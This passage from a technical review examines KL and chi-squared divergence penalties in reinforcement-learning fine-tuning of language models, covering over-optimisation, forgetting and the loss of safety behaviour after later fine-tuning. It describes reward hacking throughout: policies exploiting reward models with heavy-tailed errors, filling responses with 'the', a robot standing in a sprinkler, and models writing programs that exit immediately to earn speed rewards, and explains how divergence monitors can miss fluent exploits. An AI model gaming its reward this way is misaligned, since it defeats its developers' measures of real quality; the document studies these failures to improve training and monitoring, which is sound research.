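If quality is light-tailed, the same argument also limits the damage, because average quality cannot fall far at a small divergence. But if harm is heavy-tailed, the proof applies with harm in place of reward, and average harm can grow without limit as the divergence tends to zero.

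The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, which would allow quality to improve.

They are more pessimistic about a divergence budget, where a cap or a controller holds the divergence at a fixed value. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. At a fixed divergence, the policy can make its exploits more extreme only by exploiting less often or lowering the quality of its ordinary responses. Once exploits supply most of the reward, lowering quality loses less reward than exploiting less often. They therefore expect quality to end near its starting level, although they do not prove it.

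### Light-tailed and independent errors

The contrasting theorem is much more favourable to KL. Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus an independent error, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Then the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β falls towards zero.

The optimal policy's weighting factor, exp(reward/β), splits into exp(quality/β) · exp(error/β). If the errors are independent of quality, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality. Quality therefore improves as much as it would with a perfect reward model and the same β, and the errors only add divergence.

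Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy's error is normally distributed with a variance of 4 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and zero for all others. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from responses of near-average quality with large positive errors.

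The paper says that average quality tends to 0 as the required score rises, but the correct limit is 1, which is one standard deviation above average. Among the middling responses, the better ones need less luck to reach a high score, so selection favours the top of that range. The example still supports the paper's point, because quality stops improving at that limit however strong the selection.

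This kind of dependence may explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline. Kwa and colleagues suggest that text with large errors may also have features that make it worse, and call for more research on why.

They also simulated best-of-n with independent light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. Quality had a standard deviation of 2 and the error usually had a standard deviation of 1, so quality accounted for most of the variation in proxy reward. With normal errors, which are light-tailed, quality kept rising up to n = 65,536. With heavy-tailed lognormal or Student-t errors, it usually started to decline at an n between about 100 and 1,000, which corresponds to a divergence of 3.6 to 5.9 nats. With errors from the even heavier-tailed Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, quality never rose noticeably.

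### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 short passages written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier could have come from a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues concluded that both models' scores were probably light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors in those scores were too.

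A sample of 16,000 responses contains almost no information about scores that occur once in a million. The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring text with an adversarial method that repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.2377, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would diverge from it by 13.35 nats.

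The paper reports a resulting gain in average reward of 0.02571, but its printed sum, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), comes to 0.0190. The larger figure is correct only if Llama's average reward is −0.3329, which would make the subtraction an addition. Either gain is negligible, although the square-root bound allows a gain of up to 5.2 standard deviations at 13.35 nats.

A KL monitor can detect exploits that rely on gibberish the reference would essentially never write, because each use adds a great deal of divergence, about 1,335 nats in this example. It will miss fluent exploits that the reference writes occasionally, like the once-in-a-million behaviour at 9.2 nats per use. A search that ignores fluency is not a good way to find these.

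To see this failure in training, Kwa and colleagues deliberately added a heavy-tailed error to the reward. They tuned a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO and treated a reward model's score as the true quality. The proxy reward was that score plus an error based on how many times the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than normal. Later, the policy filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion.

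This result depends on the training settings. The rewards were not clipped, and clipping would have prevented the failure. But clipping can introduce its own error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent would no longer take huge gains or losses into account.

### The guarantee for bounded errors

Clipping works because it limits how much the policy can gain from a single response. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, a small divergence does provide a guarantee.

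The average error changes only when probability moves from some responses to others. Moving a share T of the total probability can change it by at most M·T. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that T is at most √(KL/2). The gap between average proxy reward and average quality can therefore change by at most

M · √(KL/2)

The bound on the change in an average is 10% of M at 0.02 nats, 50% at 0.5 nats and 100% at 2 nats, where M is the width of the range the average must stay within. The average can never change by more than M, so the bound adds nothing from 2 nats upwards. Best-of-19 sampling already has a divergence of about 2 nats.

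A sharper inequality would not help much. A policy that moves all its probability onto the 13.5% of the reference's responses with the largest errors diverges from the reference by only 2 nats. If those responses have errors at the top of the range and the others have errors at the bottom, the average error rises by 86% of M, the width of the range.

M is also the width of the range of possible errors, which may be far larger than a typical error. If the reward model scores the −1,000 response from the earlier example as ordinary, M is at least 1,000. At a divergence of 0.082 nats, the bound then allows the gap to grow by up to 203, while the actual change is 10.

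Even a good bound of this kind does not show which of two policies is worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a policy can move far from the starting model in a direction where the evaluator remains accurate, and that a small change can concentrate probability on a nearby exploit.

### Correlated proxies and chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtained a guarantee that needs no limit on the size of individual errors in the proxy. People usually choose a proxy because it follows the true goal in familiar behaviour, so they call a proxy "r-correlated" if it has a positive correlation r with true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy. In preference tuning, the base policy is the reference model. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns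 less true reward than the base policy.

Their guarantee uses chi-squared divergence in place of KL:

χ²(π ‖ ρ) = E_π[π(y | x)/ρ(y | x)] − 1

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself. In the 1% example, each harmful response has a ratio of 10,000, so chi-squared is about 100, while KL is only 0.082 nats.

Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and P the gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

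G ≥ (1/r) · [P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The proof uses the part of the proxy that true reward does not explain, which has variance 1 − r² under the base policy in standardised units. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a policy at chi-squared divergence χ² from the base policy can change the average of this part by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). If the proxy's average has risen by more than that, average true reward must have risen too.

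Suppose r is 0.8. At a chi-squared of 1, a proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees that true reward has improved. In the 1% example, the same guarantee requires a gain of about 6 standard deviations. If each harmful response scores 3 standard deviations above average, the proxy gains only 0.03 standard deviations. The developer then has no guarantee that true reward has improved, and so has a reason to investigate that the KL figure doesn't provide.

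By the same inequality, average quality can change by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference, even when there are rare disasters. In the −1,000 example, χ² is 100, so the limit is ten standard deviations, which is exactly how far average quality fell.

A developer can estimate r by having people rate a sample of the reference model's responses. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the reward model's mean squared error on those responses is a fraction e of the variance in true reward, then r is at least 1 − e. The guarantee can also be too strict. They construct cases where no policy can meet its condition, even though some policy improves on the reference model in both true reward and the reward model's score.

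### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the divergence compares. KL penalties usually compare the two policies' choices in each situation, but a policy can also change which situations arise. In their simulation of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy's choices stayed similar to the base policy's, with slightly less insulin at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

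In a simpler example, training raises the probability that an agent leaves a safe state from 1% to 2% at each step. The divergence at each step in the safe state is only 0.004 nats, but the chance that the agent has left after 100 steps rises from 63% to 87%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of divergences, no penalty based on the average divergence between choices can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

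The paper instead compares "occupancy measures", meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Its five experimental settings include a traffic simulator in which the proxy was average speed. An unrestrained policy there stopped a car on a slip road so that motorway traffic could move freely. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy ignored the political damage caused by restrictions. In a small grid world, a robot meant to water tomatoes could instead stand in a sprinkler, which made every plant appear watered.

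The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL between choices | Chi-squared between occupancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
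| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Preference tuning | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In the pandemic and glucose settings, a penalty on choices prevented the disaster but did not clearly improve on the base policy. The occupancy penalty improved on the base policy in both settings.

For a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent, because its choices fully determine the text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train agents over many turns or with tools. A developer using KL can largely avoid the problem by summing the divergence over a whole episode instead of averaging it over steps, although rare behaviour can still add little to the total. If the environment responds to both policies in the same way, the total equals the divergence between complete episodes, which is at least as large as the divergence between outcomes.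 In the safe-state example, the total is 0.17 nats over 100 steps, while the average is only 0.0017 nats per step.

### Results for preference tuning

The preference-tuning experiment trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The best chi-squared and KL penalties achieved similar median rewards, but the chi-squared runs were more consistent. When GPT-4o mini compared the tuned policies' responses with the supervised model's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The KL runs won between 12% and 54%, because one of them had exploited the proxy even though it used the same penalty coefficient as the others.

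Chi-squared was also less sensitive to the coefficient. It improved on the supervised model at every value tested across a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two neighbouring values.

This comparison may make chi-squared look better than it is. The KL runs used k3 in the training loss, which in effect penalises forward KL and so does little to discourage new behaviour. A penalty with the gradient of reverse KL might have done better.

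Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrived at chi-squared through a different question, how far a developer can trust a reward model on a new policy's outputs. If the reward model has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.1 when it compares pairs of responses from the reference, its average error can be as large as 0.1 · √(1 + χ²) when one response in each pair comes from the new policy. In the 1% example, that is about 1.0, ten times the original error. Huang and colleagues define chi-squared with an extra factor of one half, so its value in the example would be about 50 by their definition.

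Adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty limits more tightly how much the policy can raise the probability of rare responses. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). With the chi-squared penalty added, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. When R/β is 10, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

One of their examples shows how a reward model can be wrong about rare answers. The reference gives a safe answer of quality 0.5 half the time. Two rare answers, one of quality 1 and the other of quality 0, each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. Another answer, of quality 0, has the remaining probability. With 1,000 labelled pairs, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case the reward model may rank them in the wrong order.

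With β at 0.072, DPO then gives half its probability to the safe answer and half to the worthless rare one, at a divergence of 3.5 nats. The average quality is 0.25, about the same as the reference's. A smaller β moves more probability to the worthless answer. The paper's alternative, χPO, changes DPO's loss to include a chi-squared penalty. With a suitable β, it limits the worthless answer's probability to roughly 3%.

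They compared the two methods by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows win rates against a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

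χPO was far more robust to a small β, but at the standard setting in the first row the difference was not significant. At the same β, χPO also kept the policy closer to the reference as measured by KL. The results therefore support chi-squared as a forgiving penalty, but they do not show that it would detect failures that KL would miss.

### What chi-squared costs to estimate

Chi-squared is much harder to estimate than KL, because a few responses with very large ratios can dominate the average. If the log ratios of a policy's responses are normally distributed with a mean of K nats, their variance must be 2K, and chi-squared is exp(2K) − 1. The table shows how many independent responses a developer would need to reduce the standard error to 10% of each divergence, ignoring variation between prompts.

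| KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Responses for KL | Responses for chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 100 | 5,600 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 40 | 2.2 million |
| 10 | 490 million | 20 | 49 billion |

Ordinary drift can also make a rare behaviour hard to detect with chi-squared. The 1% example adds about 100, which is obvious when the policy has barely moved but would be hard to notice in a total of 22,000. Chi-squared is therefore most useful as a monitor within about 2 nats of the reference.

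Outside the preference-tuning experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues needed two precautions to keep their occupancy estimates stable. They limited the penalty on any one action, because numerical errors otherwise stopped training. They also discarded the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating chi-squared. Discarding these values is reasonable for a training penalty, but a monitor that did so would exclude the harmful responses in the 1% example.

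Sorting the sampled responses by log ratio and reading those at the top takes much less computation. If a policy has changed only as in the 1% example, its harmful responses have log ratios of 9.2 and all the others are close to zero, so sorting puts the harmful ones at the top. In a policy that has drifted by 10 nats, ordinary log ratios typically vary by about 4.5 on either side of 10. A harmful response at 9.2 falls within that range, so finding it requires checking what the responses say.

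## What a large divergence does and does not show

A policy can move many nats from the reference without its answers getting better or worse, because divergence counts every change in probability, including changes that no reader would care about. Divergence can help predict the loss of abilities that the model had before tuning, but how well it does so varies widely between experiments.

### Harmless changes

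Suppose training teaches a model to open every answer with "Thanks for your question". The table shows the reference model's probability for each word, given the words before it, assuming each word is one token.

| Word | Probability under the reference | Log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| for | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| your | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| question | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Whole phrase | 0.00021 | 8.47 |

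If the policy then continues as the reference would after the same words, the rest of the answer adds nothing to the log ratio, which is 8.47 nats for every response to every prompt. The estimate is already exact, so more samples would not improve it.

A developer can find the cause of a large divergence by averaging the log ratios at each position in the response. Here the first word accounts for almost three-quarters of the total. The developer can also start the reference model's response with the phrase and measure only the divergence in what follows, which is about 1.5 nats if the full divergence is 10 nats.

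A change of language or layout works in much the same way. Suppose that, when asked a question in Welsh, the reference replies in Welsh only once in 1,000 times and otherwise in English. A policy that always replies in Welsh diverges by at least 6.9 nats on those prompts, although Welsh speakers would probably call it an improvement. Most of the divergence comes from the first few words, because the reference is also likely to continue in Welsh once an answer has started in Welsh.

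A change of tone can add divergence throughout a response. If the reference uses contractions such as "don't" half the time and the policy never does, each place where one could appear contributes up to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Twenty such places could contribute 13.9 nats, though the reference may give contractions a lower probability after formal text, which would reduce the total. Longer answers also accumulate more divergence even if the rate per token stays the same.

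A policy may also settle on one of many equally good answers. If the reference has 1,000 equally likely ways to phrase a reply and the policy always uses the same one, the divergence is 6.9 nats. Whether this change is harmless depends on the use, because someone who asks a factual question once won't notice it, but someone who asks for ten story ideas will.

### How much divergence a correct answer needs

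When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, it is possible to work out the least divergence that a given improvement requires. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that the closest policy that always answers correctly keeps the reference's correct responses in the same proportions and drops all the others. If the reference is right with probability p, this multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1/p. The divergence is therefore

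ln(1/p)

Going from 50% correct to 100% takes only 0.69 nats of divergence, and going from 1% to 100% takes 4.6 nats. Going from 50% to 90% takes 0.368 nats, as in the earlier two-answer example.

Real models diverge much more than this. The model that Li and colleagues tuned for correct maths answers diverged by about 300 nats over a 300-token answer. Almost all of that must reflect changes in how the model writes its answers, beyond the minimum needed to get more of them right. The extra divergence might come from a new layout, a more uniform style or a different method of reasoning, and the total doesn't show which.

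Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that a basic form of reinforcement learning converges to the closest perfect policy, under conditions that neural networks do not generally satisfy. The theorem gives a reason to expect reinforcement learning to avoid unnecessary changes, but it does not guarantee that a particular run will avoid them.

### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with checkable answers. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the examples of DAPO and GSPO, two reinforcement learning methods from 2025 that removed the penalty so that models could learn more. In GRPO, the penalty was mainly meant to prevent overoptimisation. This is less of a risk when a program checks the answers, although the program may check only the final answer.

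Experiments with and without the penalty mostly support dropping it for these tasks. When Shah and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics, raising the penalty coefficient lowered scores for both stable ways of applying the penalty. Luo and colleagues found that GRPO's penalty made it harder for models to learn new tasks and did not stop them forgetting old ones.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and GRPO with no penalty. The two versions showed similar gains on the training task and similar declines in performance on other tasks, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

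The penalty can be worth keeping when training is asynchronous, meaning the model learns from responses written by an older copy of itself. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, with three amounts of delay. Some runs were unstable without a penalty. Subtracting k1 from the reward or adding k3 to the loss stabilised these runs with a coefficient of only 0.005, a tenth of the smallest value in the paper's competition-maths experiments.

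Whether a run had a penalty is a poor guide to how far the model moved. One of Chen's penalised GRPO runs ended at a forward KL of 70.6 nats, with no loss on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their reinforcement learning runs, yet those models stayed closer to the original than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, and their scores on older tasks barely changed. A developer who drops the penalty should still keep a copy of the reference model to measure divergence, because the training software no longer needs one and may not report the divergence itself.

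### Forgetting in "RL's Razor"

Training a neural network on a new task can make it worse at older ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning seemed to cause less of it than supervised fine-tuning.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, trying dozens of configurations for each method. They then tested it on unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding. With supervised fine-tuning, gains on the new task came with substantial losses on these benchmarks. In mathematics, even a small gain came with a sharp loss. They found the same trade-off when they repeated the chemistry experiment using supervised fine-tuning on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

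The researchers needed hundreds of runs to find out what predicted the losses, so they used a very small image network. They first trained it on two tasks, recognising items of clothing and telling odd digits from even ones. In the digit task, any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 for a picture of a 6. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

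On the digit task, a quadratic function of forward KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL reached an R² of 0.93, and total variation, which measures how much probability has moved between answers, reached 0.80. Measures of how much the network's weights or internal activity had changed reached at most 0.58.

The same kind of curve fit the language models less well, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noise in estimating divergence and accuracy. That may be part of the reason, but language models also have many more abilities to lose, and the new task may not affect them all equally.

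### The oracle test

A correlation between divergence and forgetting could arise because reinforcement learning happens to reduce both. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which entirely correct training labels for the digit task would change the network least. They used these labels, which they called the "oracle" distribution, for supervised fine-tuning.

For example, suppose the network's input is a 6, and it gives each even digit a probability of 0.19 and each odd digit 0.01. Training on any of three sets of labels would make it answer correctly every time.

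| Labels for even digits | Reverse KL if the network learns them exactly (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.66 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 0.97 |
| All five even digits, equally often | 0.05 |

The last row is the oracle. It rescales the network's own probabilities for the correct digits so that they add up to one. (The paper's appendix defines the oracle with forward KL, which is infinite for any labels that rule out the odd digits. Reverse KL avoids the problem and gives this answer.)

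Supervised fine-tuning on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on labels generated by a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results on both tasks. The outputs the network learned therefore mattered more than the training algorithm. This is good evidence that unnecessary divergence causes forgetting in the small network. The researchers did not run the oracle test on a language model, where finding the ideal labels would be much harder.

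### A weaker link in "Retaining by Doing"

Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, then tested it on the other two tasks, competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks. In one case, supervised fine-tuning on Countdown reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate in a separate test of general conversation from 41.6% to zero, while after reinforcement learning with GRPO it was 42.0%.

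The table shows results for their two smallest models. The first number in each cell is the forward KL in nats, and the second is the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points. "Own answers" means supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model, and "Expert answers" means the same with correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model and training task | Own answers | Expert answers | GRPO |
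|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

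In every row, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss. But in four of the six rows, the supervised method with the larger divergence caused the smaller loss of the two. Divergence is an even less reliable guide to loss when comparing different tasks. The Llama model diverged by 70.6 nats while learning Countdown and lost nothing, while the Qwen model diverged by 3.0 nats on general knowledge and lost 14 points.

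The paper reports a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and loss, which matches the 18 results in the table. Squaring this gives an R² of 0.27 for a straight line, which is not directly comparable with the R² values of 0.96 and 0.71 because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve. The shape of the fit matters because the four supervised Countdown runs have far larger divergences than the rest. Using the logarithm of the divergence raises the correlation to about 0.62.

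Shenfeld's language-model result comes from a single base model, while Chen's figure pools two models and three tasks with very different levels of divergence. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples and measured losses in different abilities than Shenfeld did. Chen's lower figure therefore does not refute the earlier result, but it is more relevant to a developer who hopes to apply the same limit to different models and tasks.

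### Forward KL and limits set in reverse KL

Both papers' main results use forward KL, so their values cannot serve as limits for a monitor that uses reverse KL. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly half the time, and training makes a wrong answer less likely.

| Chance of a correct answer after training | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
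| 99% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99.99% | 3.91 | 0.69 |

Forward KL more than doubles between the last two rows, while reverse KL barely changes and a user would rarely notice the difference. A forward KL of several hundred nats, as in the Countdown runs, may partly reflect how confidently the tuned model avoids the reference's usual responses. Neither direction can be calculated from the other without the full distributions, so a developer who wants to use these findings should measure forward KL as well.

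### Later tests

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, checked whether divergence predicts forgetting when models learn new facts from documents. They trained models on synthetic news articles or biomedical texts, measured the divergence per token on the same kind of text, and compared it with declines in instruction following and mathematics.

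For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlations ranged from +0.54 to −0.55. A negative correlation means that the models that moved further forgot less. Each figure comes from six runs, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be clearly different from zero. These results therefore neither confirm the link nor rule it out.

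A KL penalty also did not reliably prevent a drop in maths scores. After training on the news articles, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 37.2 to 23.9 without a penalty, but only to 36.2 with one. The 7-billion-parameter version's score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without a penalty and to 27.6 with one.

The losses were mostly in mathematics, coding and instruction following, the skills that had improved most during the models' original post-training. Across tasks, the correlation between the earlier improvement and the later loss was at least 0.83 for three of the four models and 0.56 for the other. What a model forgets therefore seems to depend partly on how it acquired each skill, which a single divergence figure does not show.

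### Measuring divergence on the old tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that the choice of prompts explains some of the disagreement. Forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks, but training penalties and most of these studies measure divergence on the new task, and the two don't necessarily change together. Fine-tuning on chemistry could completely change a model's answers to chemistry questions without affecting its translations, or change those answers only slightly and still make its translations worse.

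They prove that the earlier bound for bounded errors also applies to forgetting if task scores replace reward-model errors, and the forward KL of whole responses to the old task's prompts replaces the reverse KL. A small divergence on those prompts therefore limits the loss in the old task's score, but from 2 nats upwards the bound does not rule out a complete collapse. A small divergence on the new task does not guarantee a limit on this loss unless the old and new prompts are sufficiently similar.

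Luo and colleagues trained models that take both images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Ordinary reinforcement learning caused serious forgetting. They suggest that earlier studies found less forgetting because they used a narrow set of tasks, or older ones that the models might have seen before. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for robot control prevented forgetting only when combined with a large pretrained model and a training method that updates relatively few parameters.

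Even divergence measured on old tasks can wrongly rank two models' performance on those tasks. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on science questions with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model had a larger forward KL on the old tasks than after supervised fine-tuning alone, yet it performed better on them.

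The researchers also examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The supervised model still relied on about 52% of the heads that the original model relied on for chemistry questions, and the final model on about 68%. This may explain why the final model kept more of its abilities, but the evidence comes from one small model. The result is compatible with Luo's bound, which is only an upper limit on the damage.

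### Safety after later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a particular use, and this can weaken its refusal of harmful requests even if the new data are harmless. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) measured how this weakening grows with divergence. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. They then fine-tuned these models on school-level maths problems, using a wide range of settings.

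Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models moved further from their starting points. At around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in all the models, although larger models generally lost less. In another 48 fine-tuning runs with Mistral, on maths problems or general instructions, divergence stayed between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token for most settings, and helpfulness collapsed above 0.3.

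A sudden drop at a similar divergence in several models could make a threshold useful. But safety had already declined at divergences below 0.3, so a trigger at that level would come too late to protect it. The result also does not show that 0.3 is a limit for preference tuning, where the training data and the direction of change differ. The paper calls its divergence "forward" KL, but its formula puts the fine-tuned model first, which makes it reverse KL as defined here.

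Sabbaghi and colleagues also developed a training method, FRPO, that prepares a model for later fine-tuning. It seeks a policy whose reward stays high even for the worst policy within a set divergence ρ of it. For small ρ, that worst-case reward is approximately

average reward − √(2ρ · variance of reward)

The second term applies the earlier square-root bound to a loss. A given divergence can lower a model's average score by less when its responses all score about the same, so FRPO puts extra weight on improving the worst responses.

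The formula's ρ is the divergence of a whole response, but the researchers chose the method's main setting using their range of 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token. Over a 200-token response, 0.3 nats per token adds up to 60 nats, far outside the range where the approximation is reliable. The setting worked well in practice, but this is weak support for the theory behind it.

In the 48 Mistral runs, models prepared with FRPO kept higher safety scores than those prepared with GRPO across the range of divergences. FRPO also helped preserve maths ability. Two versions of a 7-billion-parameter maths model, one trained with GRPO and the other with FRPO, both solved 73% of a set of competition problems. After fine-tuning on code, the GRPO version solved 42.3% of them and the FRPO version 64.5%, while their coding scores were almost identical. The damage from later fine-tuning therefore depends on the starting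 model's training, and a divergence that is acceptable for one model may be too large for another.

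## Measurements to read alongside divergence

Proxy reward and divergence can both rise smoothly while a model gets worse, so a developer needs other measurements to interpret them. The most useful is an independent quality score. The others help to explain a decline in quality, or to catch problems that don't show up in an average quality score.

### A run whose reward rose while accuracy fell

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was the sum of five terms. One scored the answer's correctness, and another scored how well the retrieved passages supported the answer. The other three were penalties for using the tool too often, repeating searches and writing malformed tool calls. The model could do well on the four terms other than correctness even when its answer was wrong.

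| Step | Training reward | Exact-match accuracy on held-out questions | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Number of searches under control |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Support from passages about 88% |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Responses too long, hitting the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Length limit already doubled |

In the book's table, reproduced above, accuracy had already dropped by step 1000, and reward collapsed at step 1302. Verma writes instead that reward was still rising at step 1302 while accuracy fell. If the table is right, a developer watching only the reward would have noticed the problem at least 300 steps late.

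Doubling the length limit did not prevent a second collapse, so Verma blamed the way the reward combined its terms. The solution was to multiply the other four terms by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and grows as the answer improves. The table does not include divergence, so the run provides no evidence of whether divergence could have served as a warning.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. When they added a second reward to the reward for correctness, the total reward usually rose while correctness collapsed. Some models learned to earn a reward for speed by writing programs that exited immediately.

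### Do reward and divergence reveal the decline?

Bajaj (2026) argues in *Evaluation Blindness* that the reward and divergence curves together give no signal of the decline in quality when a policy exploits its reward model. The reward rises, as expected in training, and the divergence can stay within its limit, so only a separate evaluation can reveal the decline. Bajaj uses the title phrase for this kind of failure, during which every measurement in use looks normal. The argument relies on the results of Gao and colleagues and adds no new experiment.

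A developer who has only the divergence and proxy reward curves can't tell from them when the gold reward peaks, because neither curve bends or jumps at that point. But Gao's results show that divergence predicts the gold reward well in a given set-up, so a developer who has run a pilot knows roughly where to expect the decline.

In the earlier best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at 6.25 nats, and the gain has fallen to 0.8 by 16 nats. If a better reward model halves β, the gain at 16 nats is 2.4 and still rising, so the same divergence no longer indicates over-optimisation.

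Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a real example of this dependence on the reward model in *InfoRM*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against two kinds of proxy and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model for the gold score. The gold score eventually fell as divergence grew when the proxy was an ordinary reward model. When the proxy was InfoRM, which is designed to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences, the proxy and gold scores both kept rising.

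Li and colleagues provide some evidence that divergence can give an early warning. Before combining several rewards, they briefly trained a policy on each one alone and gave priority to the reward that moved the policy least. In every setting they tested, that reward was correctness. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a reward for brevity, the model trained this way solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when they simply added the rewards. However, this compares rewards from a common starting point and does not establish a safe level of divergence. The ranking may also depend on the measure, since one of their models had moved further by forward KL and another by reverse KL.

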